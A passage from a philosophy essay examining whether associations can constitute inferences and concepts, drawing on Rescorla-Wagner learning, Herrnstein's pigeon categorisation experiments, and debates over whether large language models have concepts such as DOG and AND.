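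A one-way association could explain this pattern. Reading the sentence might set up a temporary link from 3 to 8 but none from 8 to 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that associations ideally work equally well both ways, but other accounts let their strength differ by direction, as with TOUCAN and GREEN. Reverberi and colleagues also tested sentences like "a before b" and "all a with b", which present two items in a fixed order too, but found no such effect. The effect therefore seems to depend on the word "if" and not just on the order of the numbers. That supports a rule for "if" but leaves open whether people have one for "and".

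There is some reason for caution about hidden premises. In two large experiments, Tal and Mudrik (2024) could not reproduce an earlier finding that people can add digits they are not aware of seeing. They did not test modus ponens. Reverberi, Burigo and Cherubini (2009) had already reported modus ponens with a hidden premise in *A subliminal premise can automatically trigger an elementary deductive inference*, a forerunner of the 2012 study, but a replication by other researchers would still be useful.

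Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment by Handley, Newstead and Trippas in which nothing was hidden. People read modus ponens arguments and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. Some of the arguments were valid but had absurd conclusions, such as that a feather is heavy. People judged validity faster and more accurately than believability. Absurd conclusions hardly affected their judgments of validity, but the validity of the arguments interfered with their judgments of believability. Experience links feathers with lightness, so that association should have made "a feather is heavy" easy to dismiss.

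Their remaining example is less direct. People who go through a humiliating initiation to join a group often end up liking it more than people who joined without one. Association alone should make them like it less, because they now link the group with unpleasant feelings. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suppose that the new members reason unconsciously: only a stupid person would suffer this for a poor group, I am not stupid, so the group must be excellent. The effect disappears in people with lowered self-esteem, as it should if they lack the premise "I am not stupid". The explanation fits, but nobody has observed these thoughts, and self-esteem may matter for other reasons.

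### Changing a transition by reasons or by conditioning

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose distinguishing associations from inferences by what changes them. Psychologists weaken an association by extinction, in which one thing repeatedly occurs without the other, or by counterconditioning, in which it occurs with something of the opposite kind. Pavlov's dogs would gradually stop salivating if the bell kept ringing without food. Argument does not weaken an association, so someone who has come to associate the thought that Donald Trump is president with the thought that the sun will one day explode will not lose the association on hearing that the two are unrelated.

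Evidence can immediately change what a person infers. Suppose you learn that bananas are really red, and that all the yellow ones you have seen were part of a prank. You will stop inferring that a banana is yellow, without needing repeated trials in which bananas turn out red.

However, the evidence here changes a belief. You no longer believe that bananas are yellow, so you can't use modus ponens to draw conclusions from that belief, but the rule hasn't changed. The logician who rejects modus ponens shows that even a considered argument against a rule may leave it in place. So the test applies to the beliefs a thinker reasons with, and doesn't show that the basic transitions respond to reasons.

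The test might also conflict with the requirement about logical form. A system could be trained on thousands of pairs in which "p and q" is followed by p, until it makes the step correctly with new sentences. Further training, with some other sentence following "p and q", might then remove the habit. The step would depend on form, like an inference, but could be extinguished, like an association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect dependence on form and resistance to extinction to occur together in inference, which may be true of people but not of every learning system.

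A transition can resist extinction without being an inference. An engineer could build a machine that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet", however often the streets stayed dry in the rain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count this transition as neither an association nor an inference, because its rule depends on rain and streets rather than on logical form.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

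Boghossian thinks that inference requires more than a built-in rule. His Taking Condition is that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of this. He wants to explain the inferences for which we assess people's rationality. In such an inference, the premises are the person's reason for believing the conclusion, that reason can be good or bad, and the person is responsible for how well they reasoned. Boghossian argues that a transition between thoughts that simply happens in someone's mind has none of these features, even if it depends on what the thoughts are about. He excludes machines because we hold their designers or users responsible instead, and animals because he doubts that they could have done otherwise.

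The condition threatens a regress that goes back to a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. A woman believes that it rained, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. To infer that the streets are wet, she must take these beliefs to support that conclusion. If taking them to support it is a third belief, she seems to be reasoning from three premises, and must take all three to support the conclusion. That would be a fourth belief, and so on without end. A similar problem arises if she inferred the third belief, because she must then already have taken something else to support it.

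McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, consider whether it helps to treat taking as an intuition, an immediate impression that the conclusion follows. They agree that this might explain how a thinker could take the premises to support the conclusion without inferring that they do. But they do not see how the intuition could lead the thinker to the conclusion without acting as another premise. This view would also still require small children to have some concept of support, which seems demanding.

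Boghossian accepts the appeal to intuition. He answers the other difficulty with the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. This general intention guides each stroke without the player having to infer anything from it. Boghossian adds that in quick inferences we tacitly take the premises to support the conclusion, much as we use a phone by rules that we once followed deliberately and now follow without attention. He conjectures that children understand "follows from" at about three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality, but says he does not know the research.

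One argument for the Taking Condition is that it would be very odd to say "my horoscope is good, so I will pass the test, but my horoscope does not support that". McHugh and Way reply that a weaker requirement explains the oddness equally well, namely that someone who infers must not think the premises fail to support the conclusion. A pigeon with no opinion about whether they do would meet this weaker requirement. Wright (2012), in a comment on Boghossian, also concludes that we should drop the Taking Condition.

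The Taking Condition would cause particular trouble for theories of concepts. If Båve used "infer" in Boghossian's sense, nobody could have AND without already having a concept of support. Having that concept would presumably depend on making certain inferences too, and nobody could make those without already having it. Båve insists that small children can satisfy his definition, which suggests that he needs a less demanding notion of inference.

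### Building inferences out of associations

Mazzone (2021), in *An associative account of inferences*, thinks that the contrast between inference and "mere association" owes much of its force to an ambiguity. People call a transition associative when they mean one of the following:

- One state triggers the other directly, and the thinker does not represent any relation between the two things.
- The transition is automatic, without conscious control.
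- It takes place in a network of nodes that excite and inhibit one another.

Mazzone counts a direct transition from representing one thing to representing another as an inference only in the weakest sense. An automatic transition can be an inference in a stronger sense if it uses a representation of how the two things are related. If the brain is a network of nodes, even the most careful conscious reasoning is associative in the sense that it runs on links between nodes. So we can't tell whether a system draws inferences just from its being a network.

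Mazzone gives the example of someone who sees a fin above the water and imagines the rest of the shark. The shape of the fin might call up the shape of the body directly. Or it might activate a schema, a stored structure that represents a shark's parts and how they fit together, which then supplies the missing parts. In that case the schema plays the same role as the premise "if there is a fin like that, there is a shark's body below it". Similarly, a schema that represents fire as causing smoke would let someone think that fire causes smoke, and not merely think of fire and then of smoke.

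Mazzone describes a series of stages. The simplest transitions are direct. Others go through schemas, first ones the thinker is unaware of and later ones the thinker could become aware of. Some transitions are conscious but barely monitored, and in the last stage a person deliberately looks for counterexamples. Mazzone calls all of these inferences in a broad sense, but only the last stage, with formal rules, fits philosophers' standard picture of inference.

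Mazzone uses the Wason selection task to show that formal rules come late. Participants see four cards, marked D, K, 5 and 8, and know that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has an 8 on the other. The answer is D and 5, since only a card with a D and a number other than 8 would break the rule. Most people choose D alone, or D and 8. They do far better with "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19", which has the same form. Mazzone concludes that everyday reasoning depends mostly on schemas for familiar subjects.

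These results are weaker evidence against built-in rules than Mazzone suggests. Most people choose D, as modus ponens would lead them to. They go wrong on the 5, which requires modus tollens, the step from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that only modus ponens is built in, but they would then have to reconsider their account of the initiations, according to which people use modus tollens without being aware of it.

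Mazzone's schemas also have to represent how the fin and the body are related, and the system has to use that representation to get from one to the other. If the fin only activates a "shark" node, which then activates an image of the body, the system has made two direct associations instead of one. Mazzone makes a good case that a network could meet this requirement, but one would have to show it for each network separately.

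### A learned feeling of reliability

Shea proposes a feeling of reliability, which is meant to be simpler than Boghossian's taking but richer than a bare transition. It would accompany steps between conscious thoughts and roughly reflect how reliable steps of that type have been. The thinker can have this feeling without having a concept of reliability or support. The thinker goes on smoothly when the feeling is strong and is more likely to hesitate or check when it is weak.

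People would learn from experience which types of step feel reliable. A type of step comes to feel less reliable if it leads to contradictions or failed expectations, or if other people react badly to it. Anyone who reasoned with "tonk" would soon run into contradictions, so those steps would never come to feel reliable. Students who take a logic course become more fluent with modus tollens and more hesitant about inferring p from "if p then q" and q, and Shea expects their feelings of reliability to change accordingly.

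The proposal avoids the regress because the feeling is not a premise. The premises trigger both the step and the feeling, and the feeling then affects how much the thinker relies on the conclusion. The feeling needs no further check, as long as it is accurate often enough to be useful.

Shea hypothesizes that all inferences between conscious thoughts come with some degree of the feeling, but he leaves open whether it is part of what makes them inferences. He uses it to explain why some conclusions seem to follow and others do not. For example, Boghossian's gloomy character thinks of the world's suffering whenever he is having fun, but that thought does not seem to follow.

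The gloomy character is a difficult example for Shea. There is always a great deal of suffering in the world, so the character's step never leads from a truth to a falsehood. Shea calls a step reliable if its conclusion is likely to be true when its premise is, and by that standard this one is perfectly reliable. No failed expectation would ever make it feel unreliable. Shea could say that other people find the remark odd and that their reactions keep the feeling of reliability weak. But then the feeling would partly track what other people accept, and we would still want to know what they notice about the step that makes it seem odd to them.

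An artificial system could plausibly have a signal that tracks how well a transition has worked in the past and affects how much the system relies on that transition. If only the signal's role matters, then under Shea's proposal, such a system is closer to a human reasoner. If the signal must be felt, we first have to decide whether networks feel anything.

### Does ease make people think they understand a concept?

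Shea expects fluency to contribute strongly to whether a step feels reliable. Fluency might also make people think they have a better grasp of the concepts involved. In *Is Concept Appraisal Modulated by Procedural or Declarative Manipulations?* (2022), Thorne, Quilty-Dunn, Shea and colleagues taught people new categories and varied how easy the material was to take in.

In one experiment, 41 people learned six families of birds from pictures. They saw the pictures of three families one family at a time, which makes learning feel easier, and the pictures of the other three mixed together. They overestimated how well they would do on a later test only for the families they had seen one at a time. But they did not rate themselves as knowing more about those families or as better able to explain them to someone else.

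In another experiment, 114 people read about fictional species of ants in either Times New Roman or an ornate font that is hard to read. The plain font made people slightly more confident in their test answers (2.49 against 2.16 on a five-point scale), but it made no difference to how well they thought they knew or could explain the species. In an experiment with 89 visitors to Tate Modern, larger pictures made people think they had done better at telling minimalist from expressionist paintings, when they had not. Thorne and colleagues also asked the visitors how much there was to learn about the two styles and how far one could generalise from a few examples, and the size of the pictures had no reliable effect on the answers. They did not ask how well the visitors understood the styles.

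The evidence that fluency has no effect is weak, since the samples were modest and the font barely changed people's confidence. Information about causes did have some effect. Thorne and colleagues tested another 188 participants and told some of them how the ants' features were connected, for example that iron in the blood weakens the immune system. These people rated their knowledge of the ants between 2.55 and 2.70 on average, compared with 2.22 for people who learned only the list of features. In a follow-up with 196 people, the ratings rose only for those who learned that a single feature caused all the others.

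Fonts and picture sizes affect how easily people take in information, which is different from how easily they move from one thought to another. A closer test would vary how much people practise going from "this is a Kehoe ant" to "it has a weak immune system", then ask them how well they understand what a Kehoe ant is. Their answers would still be a doubtful guide to whether they had the concept, since the 188 participants expected to classify about 50 per cent of the ants correctly but classified about 75 per cent.

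## How do these theories classify a system whose associations have strengths?

Hume, Peacocke and Båve all describe transitions that a thinker must be ready to make, but none of them quantifies that readiness. In conditioned animals and neural networks, we can often measure how strong an association is. To say that such a system has a concept once the relevant association is strong enough, we would need to specify a threshold.

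### How strong is strong enough?

The most influential rule for how associations gain strength comes from Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972. On this rule, animals learn from surprise. Whenever a cue occurs, the strength of its link to an outcome moves part of the way towards what actually happened. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, use a version that amounts to this:

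new strength = old strength + learning rate × (outcome − prediction)

The outcome is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, or 0 if that sum is negative. Every cue starts with a strength of 0.

Suppose a system's "dog" state is the only cue, its trainer always triggers the "animal" state right after it, and the learning rate is 0.2. The first pairing raises the strength of the association from 0 to 0.2, which is 0.8 short of the maximum of 1. The second pairing closes a fifth of that gap, raising the strength to 0.36. Each pairing leaves four fifths of the previous gap, so the strength after n pairings is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

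| Pairings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

If the threshold for having the concept is an association strength of 0.5, the system acquires the concept at the fourth pairing, but if the threshold is 0.9, it does so only at the eleventh.

Paskewitz and colleagues assume only that an animal responds more as the strength in this rule rises, and they leave open how much more. At a strength of 0.5, one animal might respond nearly every time and another hardly ever. The figure of 0.5 would be less arbitrary than most if strength were the probability of a transition, because the transition would then be more likely than not above that point, but this rule does not define strength that way.

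The same strength can also result from different training histories. If "animal" follows "dog" only half the time, the strength eventually hovers around 0.5, however long training lasts. So a system that has just begun to learn a perfect regularity can have about the same strength as a system that has finished learning an unreliable one. It would be strange if the two systems had the concept to the same extent.

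A threshold of 0.9 gives some protection against flukes, but so would 0.85 or 0.95. The number of pairings needed to reach it also depends on the learning rate, which Paskewitz and colleagues adjust by hand, using 0.3 for some simulations and 0.2 for others. At 0.3, the system would cross the two thresholds at the second and seventh pairings. In *RW1972*, Navarro writes the learning rate as the product of one number for the cue and one for the outcome, so a system could cross the same threshold sooner with one cue than with another.

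We could avoid choosing a figure if learning contained a sudden jump. Under the rule it doesn't, because each gain is smaller than the one before. But Gallistel, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, reanalysed data from animal experiments and found that individual animals usually learn abruptly. The smooth curves in textbooks come from averaging animals that made the jump at different times. If Gallistel is right, the rule describes individuals badly, and there may be a natural line between an animal that has learned an association and one that hasn't. That line would mark when the animal starts to respond, and we would still need a reason to think that it starts to have a concept at the same point.

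Alternatively, a theory may not need an exact threshold. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, a system might clearly lack the concept at a strength of 0.02, clearly have it at 0.99, and be a borderline case in between. This is a good answer to the demand for an exact figure, but it assumes that a stronger association brings a system closer to having the concept.

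### Does extinction remove the concept?

Suppose that after the eleventh pairing the "dog" state starts to occur without the "animal" state. The strength falls by a fifth each time, from 0.91 to 0.73, 0.59 and then 0.47. The system loses the concept the first time "animal" fails to follow if the threshold is 0.9, and the third time if it is 0.5. But a person who comes across three robot dogs still has the concept DOG.

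In real animals, extinction seems to leave much of the association in place. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes how an extinguished response can return after time passes, after the animal encounters the outcome again without the cue, or when the animal is back in the place where it first learned the association. If possessing a concept depended on the current response, a rat could lose the concept through extinction and regain it just because time had passed.

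Many researchers think these effects refute the Rescorla-Wagner rule, because they take the rule to imply that extinction erases what the animal learned. Paskewitz and colleagues reply that it implies this only if the animal ignores its surroundings. Suppose a cue has a strength of 0.9 and extinction takes place in a new room, which also acts as a cue and starts with a strength of 0. On the first trial the prediction is 0.9 but the outcome does not occur, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the cue and the room each lose 0.18. They keep losing equal amounts until the prediction reaches zero, with the cue at 0.45 and the room at −0.45. The room has become a safety signal that cancels the cue. In a different room, the cue would still produce a prediction of 0.45.

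Whether the concept survives therefore depends on whether we measure the transition or the stored link. If we measure the transition, the animal has the concept in one room and lacks it in another, which is hard to believe of any concept. The stored link is a better candidate, since the animal keeps it from room to room. But a link of 0.45 produces no transition in the extinction room, so associative strength is not the same as ease of transition.

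### A strong link to the wrong thing

A small network shows that a stronger link does not always bring a system closer to having the concept. Suppose training has left it with these probabilities for what comes next after DOG:

| Next state | Probability |
|---|---|
| LEASH | 0.45 |
| BARKS | 0.30 |
| ANIMAL | 0.20 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

If we count only transitions with a probability of at least 0.25, we include LEASH and exclude ANIMAL. Yet a dog is an animal whether or not anyone puts it on a leash, and people who have never seen a leash can think about dogs. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 adds ANIMAL but keeps LEASH. No threshold includes ANIMAL and excludes LEASH, because LEASH has the higher probability. Making the threshold vague doesn't help, because LEASH would still rank above ANIMAL.

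The probabilities must also add up to 1, so strengthening one link weakens the others. Suppose the network's trainer adds many more scenes of people walking dogs, and the probability of LEASH rises to 0.70. If the other states keep their proportions, ANIMAL falls to about 0.11. The network has learned nothing new about whether dogs are animals, but by this measure it is now further from having the concept.

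People's associations don't follow meaning closely either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that DOCTOR and NURSE are directly associated, but HORSE and ZEBRA, which are closely related in meaning, may not be.

One could object that this is the wrong probability to measure. ANIMAL follows DOG only one time in five because other states usually come first. We could instead measure how readily the system would move to ANIMAL if it were considering whether a dog is an animal. Båve's definition does something like this, since it concerns only inferences that the thinker is considering. A dog walker who nearly always thinks of leashes would easily meet this standard. But the same person would agree just as readily that dogs are smaller than elephants, which seems to have little to do with having the concept DOG. So we would still need some reason other than readiness to pick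 out the transitions that matter. The network as described also cannot consider a question, because it has only links.

### Pigeons that sort photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons could learn to pick out photographs with people in them. In *Biology Can Use Trained Animals*, Herrnstein explains that they chose people because nobody can list the visual features that determine whether a picture contains a person. People can be near or far, face any direction, appear in any light, and be half hidden behind something else.

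The pigeon was in a chamber with a screen, a key to peck and a feeder. In each session it saw about 40 slides with people and 40 without, in random order, for about a minute each. When a slide contained a person, pecking sometimes brought food. When a slide had no person, pecking brought no food and kept the slide on the screen longer.

After a few weeks of daily practice, the pigeons pecked rapidly at slides with people and slowly or not at all at the rest. They were about as accurate as the experimenters, even with slides they had never seen, so they can't simply have memorised which slides brought food. Most of the people they missed were far away or partly hidden. They sometimes pecked at slides that had no people but showed distant goats or telephone poles, or cars and bicycles.

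A distant goat looks a little like a person, but a bicycle doesn't. Herrnstein describes cars and bicycles as objects associated with people. If slides with bicycles were more likely than others to contain people, we would expect this error under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, because the shape of a bicycle would gain some strength of its own as a cue for people, much as LEASH is a cue for DOG. Under the same rule, a bird could sort the slides fairly well by adding up the strengths of many such cues, without any single state that stands for people.

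Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, repeated the experiment with trees, bodies of water and one particular woman. They used eleven pigeons and at least 1,600 slides for each category. The slides without trees included a stick of celery and a vine on a cement wall. The birds pecked at such different rates that no single rate could have served as a threshold for all of them. Herrnstein and colleagues instead ranked each bird's slides by how fast it pecked at them, and estimated the probability that a slide with a tree would rank above a slide without one. Perfect sorting would score 1 and random pecking would score 0.5. On new slides, the birds averaged 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman.

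This method measures, without a threshold, how well a bird sorts the slides, but it doesn't establish what score a bird needs to have the concept TREE. Three of the four birds in the tree experiment scored about 0.9, and the fourth scored 0.745. It would be rash to conclude that only three had the concept, because Herrnstein and colleagues point out that the scores depend partly on how hard the slides are. Easier slides might have raised the fourth bird's score above any cutoff we chose.

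Sorting well may not be enough to have a concept. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* describes other experiments in which pigeons learned to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones, and benign breast tissue from malignant. Few people would infer that those birds have the concepts CUBISM and CANCER. Their sorting matches our concepts, but they might be using different ones, or none.

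Some experiments in *Mechanisms of object recognition* are better evidence that pigeons have something like a concept. Pigeons first learned to give the same response to two classes of objects that look quite different. When they learned something new about one class, it carried over to the other without further training. This suggests that both classes had come to trigger a common internal state, to which the birds could attach new responses. A state that can take part in new transitions is closer to a component of thoughts than a fixed link between a picture and a response is.

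### The verdicts

The table below shows how the theories classify the pigeons, the small network and a large language model (a network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next).

| Theory | Pigeons: do they have PERSON? | Small network: does it have DOG? | Language model: does it have DOG and AND? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Doubtful. They have no word for people, and nobody has shown that one picture calls others to mind. | No. Its links lead to leashes and barking, not to other dogs. | Not DOG if it has learned only from text, since it has no ideas copied from sensation. Open if it also takes in images. |
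| Peacocke | Not shown. Fast pecking does not reveal whether any transition seems compelling. | No. It has no thoughts for a transition to hold between. | Open. It goes from "p and q" to p, but may not find the step compelling. |
| Båve | Open. It depends on whether a peck expresses a judgment. | No. There is no inference that it could consider. | Yes for AND, if its transitions are inferences. |
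| Conceptual role, narrow | Some concept, though perhaps not PERSON. | Only if any pattern of links will do. | Probably, because the role is so rich. |
| Conceptual role, wide | Some concept connected with how people look. | No. Nothing connects its DOG state with dogs. | Open. It may be connected with dogs only through what people have written. |
| Conceptual role, normative | No, unless getting no food counts as breaking a rule. | No. Its links are neither correct nor incorrect. | Disputed. People do correct it, but it may not be answerable for what it says. |

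Hume's transitions are associations, but he also requires a word to revive the habit of thinking of other individuals of the same kind. A pigeon that pecks a key for every person it sees might be using the key as a sort of word, but we would still have no evidence that seeing one person makes it ready to think of others. Language models do much better on this point. Given the claim that all dogs bark, a current model can mention the basenji, a breed known for not barking. But a model trained only on text lacks the sensory experience that Hume considers the source of all ideas.

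Båve's account does not credit the small network with AND, because it requires the thinker to have some concept c with which to draw the inferences, and the network has no thoughts of the form "p c q". Without this requirement, the network would qualify, and so would a stone, because on the usual view of counterfactuals, "if it considered this inference, it would draw it" is automatically true of anything that could not possibly consider the inference.

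A pigeon does not need the concept AND to have the concept PERSON, so the relevant part of Båve's account is his suggestion that concepts like HORSE depend on judgments about what one sees. The pigeons respond to people across a wide range of appearances, and the response need not be verbal. But a peck may express the judgment that there is a person in the picture, the judgment that food is coming, or no judgment at all. If the experimenter stopped giving food, the bird would gradually stop pecking, but it might still be able to tell which pictures had people in them.

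Theories of conceptual role differ most over the small network. PhilPapers' *Inferential theories of concepts* includes associative relations among those that may determine which concept something is, and gives the example that WATER might depend on its relations to CLEAR, DRINKABLE and LIQUID. A holist who accepts associative relations could say that the network has its own concept, whose role consists mostly of links to leashes and barking. That concept is unlikely to be our DOG, and it is odd that so few links would be enough for any concept. Someone who thinks only part of the role matters can deny that the network has DOG, but then has to specify which part.

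None of these classifications depends on whether a strength exceeds a particular number. Raising every probability in the small network would not give it thoughts, and we could double a pigeon's pecking rate without learning what the pecks express.

### Piantadosi and Hill on language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use conceptual role to defend the idea that language models have something like human concepts. They are answering the common objection that a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean because it has no connection with the things words refer to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this objection with a story about an octopus that listens in on a cable between two islanders and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other islander asks for help against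 a bear, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it has never had access to the world the messages describe.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that this story assumes that reference determines meaning. They think meaning comes mostly from a concept's relations to other concepts, as with JUSTICE, PRIME NUMBER and QUARK, which nobody learns by looking at samples. On this view, a model's meanings depend on how its internal states relate to one another, so we have to examine those states and can't determine the meanings from the model's architecture, training data or training task alone.

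If this is right, critics who point out that a model learned by predicting words and supporters who point out that it writes well both need more evidence to settle whether it has concepts, since neither fact directly shows its internal states.

The argument gives weaker support to the claim that a model has DOG in particular. Even the small network's states are related to one another, so Piantadosi and Hill need some account of which relations matter. A language model presumably links dogs with leashes as well as with animals, and having billions of links instead of four doesn't settle which ones matter. Perhaps a more general pattern matters, such as treating DOG and CAT alike in some contexts and differently in others. Piantadosi and Hill cautiously conclude that the models probably capture important aspects of meaning. One could accept that without agreeing that the models have the same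 concepts as we do.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) presents this reply to the octopus alongside two others. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), accept that reference matters but doubt that each speaker needs direct contact with what a word refers to. We can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community that has long used his name. A model trained on what that community wrote may inherit its reference. This reply suits a wide conceptual role better than a narrow one because it relies on a causal chain from dogs to writers to the model. Pavlick (2023) argues that we should settle the question by studying the models' representations, as Piantadosi and Hill's view also requires.

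The reply has not ended the dispute. In a 2022 survey, natural language processing researchers split about evenly on whether learning from text alone could give a model more than a trivial understanding of language. Bender and her co-authors coined the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability without regard to meaning. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude from later experiments that neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" is a good description.

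Many current models also take in images and sounds, and some act on the world through computer programs. As van Duijn and colleagues note, a model that deletes a file, then tries to open it and fails, gets some feedback on its use of the word "delete". Such models are less like the octopus, but they don't support Piantadosi and Hill's argument, because they have some of the contact with the world that Piantadosi and Hill thought unnecessary for meaning.

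### Does possession come in degrees?

Since strengths come in degrees, perhaps having a concept does too. A system whose association has a strength of 0.59 might have the concept to a moderate degree. This suggestion could mean at least three things.

Possession may be vague, so that in borderline cases there is no fact about whether a system has the concept. Båve accepts this kind of vagueness when he requires only that a thinker meet his conditions "sufficiently often".

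A thinker may instead possess a concept partially, definitely having some of what it requires and definitely lacking the rest. Someone who has read about badgers might know that they are striped and live underground but be unable to recognise one.

A thinker who seems to possess part of a concept may instead fully possess a cruder one. A toddler who says "dog" for every four-legged animal could have part of the concept DOG, or could have complete command of a concept that applies to dogs, cats and sheep, and use the word "dog" for it.

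Bulov (2023), in *Metaphysics of concepts*, defends partial possession. On his view, a concept is a set of abilities together with a further ability that coordinates them. He gives five abilities for DOG as a rough illustration:

1. telling dogs from other things
2. using the word "dog"
3. comparing and combining an image of a dog with other images
4. comparing and combining the word "dog" with other words
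5. finding relations between DOG and other concepts, such as PUPPY

Someone who has the first, third and fifth abilities, and can coordinate them, could count as having DOG. A person with only some of the abilities a concept requires possesses it partially. Bulov's example is someone who knows that *Parus* is the name of a bird with a black head but cannot tell it from other black-headed birds. He suggests that the number of abilities a person needs may differ between concepts like CHAIR and concepts like NUMBER, but he doesn't say what that number is, so counting abilities still leaves the problem of where to set the threshold.

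His degrees of possession also differ from degrees of strength. A person may have only one of the five abilities and never fail in using it, or have all five and use them unreliably. An associative strength of 0.59 could at most measure how reliable one of the abilities is.

It isn't always clear how Bulov's view applies to mistakes. He describes a woman who chats about tomtits, which are small birds, and gets their colouring right, but thinks they are mammals. He concludes that she lacks the concept TOMTIT because she can't categorise tomtits properly. Yet she seems to be wrong about tomtits in the same way that the patient with the sore thigh was wrong about arthritis. If she lacked the concept altogether, it would be hard to say what her mistake was about. Bulov could more plausibly have said that she partially possesses the concept.

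In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, McGinn argues that possessing a concept does not come in degrees, although the ability to think does. He is criticising Fodor's view that having a concept is being able to think about the things it applies to. A headache can stop someone from thinking about tables, but the person still has the concept TABLE, just as a paralysed person still has legs. Someone who thinks only about football may be much worse at thinking than a brilliant polymath, but possesses their own concepts just as fully. McGinn regards possession as more like a state than a skill, and a concept as a mental representation that we may or may not be able to use.

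The headache example is a good objection to measuring possession by performance. The rat in the extinction room is similar, because its surroundings suppress a response for which it still has a stored link. But McGinn's examples all concern people who already have the concept, so they don't show that acquiring one is all or nothing. Calling possession a state doesn't show this either, because many states have degrees. A room can be more or less warm, and the stored link in the Rescorla-Wagner rule gains strength with each pairing. To rule out degrees altogether, McGinn would have to show that a representation cannot be partly formed.

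Bulov's view describes the pigeons and the language model more informatively than a single score would. The pigeons can tell people from other things, but they don't have the word "person", and we can't tell from the experiments whether they can relate PERSON to other concepts. A model trained only on text can use the word "dog", combine it with other words and relate DOG to PUPPY, but it can't pick out a dog by sight. Each might have part of a concept, but the parts hardly overlap, so it makes little sense to ask which has more. Bulov also follows Peter van Inwagen in holding that only agents have abilities. On this view, a computer that performs a thousand calculations a second has a capacity rather than an ability. The pigeons qualify as agents, but the small network does not. Whether a language model qualifies is a separate question, which more or stronger connections would not settle.

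The pigeons might also have a complete but cruder concept. Herrnstein leaves room for this when he says they have grasped the category of person, or at least one sufficiently like it. The cruder concept might apply to anything with roughly the outline of a person, including some goats. We can't tell this from partial possession of PERSON by counting pecks, because a bird of either kind could peck at the same slides. But a bird with part of the concept PERSON makes a mistake when it pecks at a distant goat, whereas a bird with the cruder concept may be right.

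## Can easy transitions fix what a concept is about?

Whether the pigeon is wrong about the goat depends on what its concept applies to, and theories that explain concepts by transitions can't easily explain what determines this. Chalmers asks how inferences between mental states could ever determine truth conditions, which relate those states to the world.

Inferentialists share the worry. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) quotes Murzi and Steinberger, who fear that inferences cut off from experience and action would fail to "latch onto the world". Some inferentialists therefore include the step from seeing a cat to thinking "that is a cat" in the role of CAT. This helps only if the perception is already about cats, in which case something other than a transition gave it that content. If the perception is just another inner state, the step only links it to CAT and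 leaves open what either is about.

### Swapping red and green

Suppose a system has the concepts RED, GREEN and COLOUR, applies them to surfaces of a single colour, and makes four transitions:

- from RED to COLOUR
- from GREEN to COLOUR
- from RED to not GREEN
- from GREEN to not RED

If RED applies to red surfaces and GREEN to green ones, these transitions all preserve truth, so they never lead from a truth to a falsehood. All four still preserve truth if RED applies to green surfaces and GREEN to red ones. The step from RED to COLOUR then leads from a surface's being green to its being coloured, and the step from RED to not GREEN leads from its being green to its not being red. The other two steps work the same way. If the matching links are also equally strong, nothing about the transitions makes RED a concept of red rather than green.

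A richer system might not be so symmetrical. Suppose FIRE ENGINE also leads to RED, and GRASS to GREEN. If we swap only the two colours, we interpret the system as thinking that fire engines are green. We could swap FIRE ENGINE and GRASS too, but GRASS leads to PLANT and FIRE ENGINE does not. One might hope that a large network, with billions of unequal links, would allow only one interpretation.

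The general form of the argument removes this hope, because it changes what the concepts apply to and leaves the transitions between them as they were. It starts with any interpretation on which the transitions preserve truth. It then assigns each thing in the world one stand-in, so that everything is the stand-in for exactly one thing, and each concept now applies to the stand-ins of whatever it applied to before. Suppose that Fido and a certain teapot stand in for each other, and everything else stands in for itself. DOG now applies to the teapot and to every dog except Fido, and ANIMAL applies to the teapot and to every animal except Fido. The step from DOG to ANIMAL still preserves truth, because everything that now falls under DOG also falls under ANIMAL. In general, if π is the function that takes each thing to its stand-in, then whenever a set A is contained in a set B, π(A) is contained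 in π(B). Concepts that excluded each other before still do, and names and relations can be reinterpreted by the same rule.

Measuring the strengths of the links does not help fix what a concept is about. Suppose the link from DOG to ON A LEASH has a strength of 0.45, and 45 per cent of dogs are on a leash. Since each thing has exactly one stand-in, 45 per cent of the things that fall under DOG on the new interpretation also fall under ON A LEASH on that interpretation. Even if a system's link strengths matched the world's frequencies perfectly, they would match equally well on both interpretations.

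Perhaps no concept could apply to a class like "all dogs except Fido, plus a teapot". Ruling out such classes would still not block the original swap, because red surfaces and green surfaces are equally suitable classes. It would also rely on something other than the transitions to fix what a concept is about. Chalmers counts permutations like these among the reasons why work on general theories of content stalled in the mid-1990s.

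### Addition and quaddition

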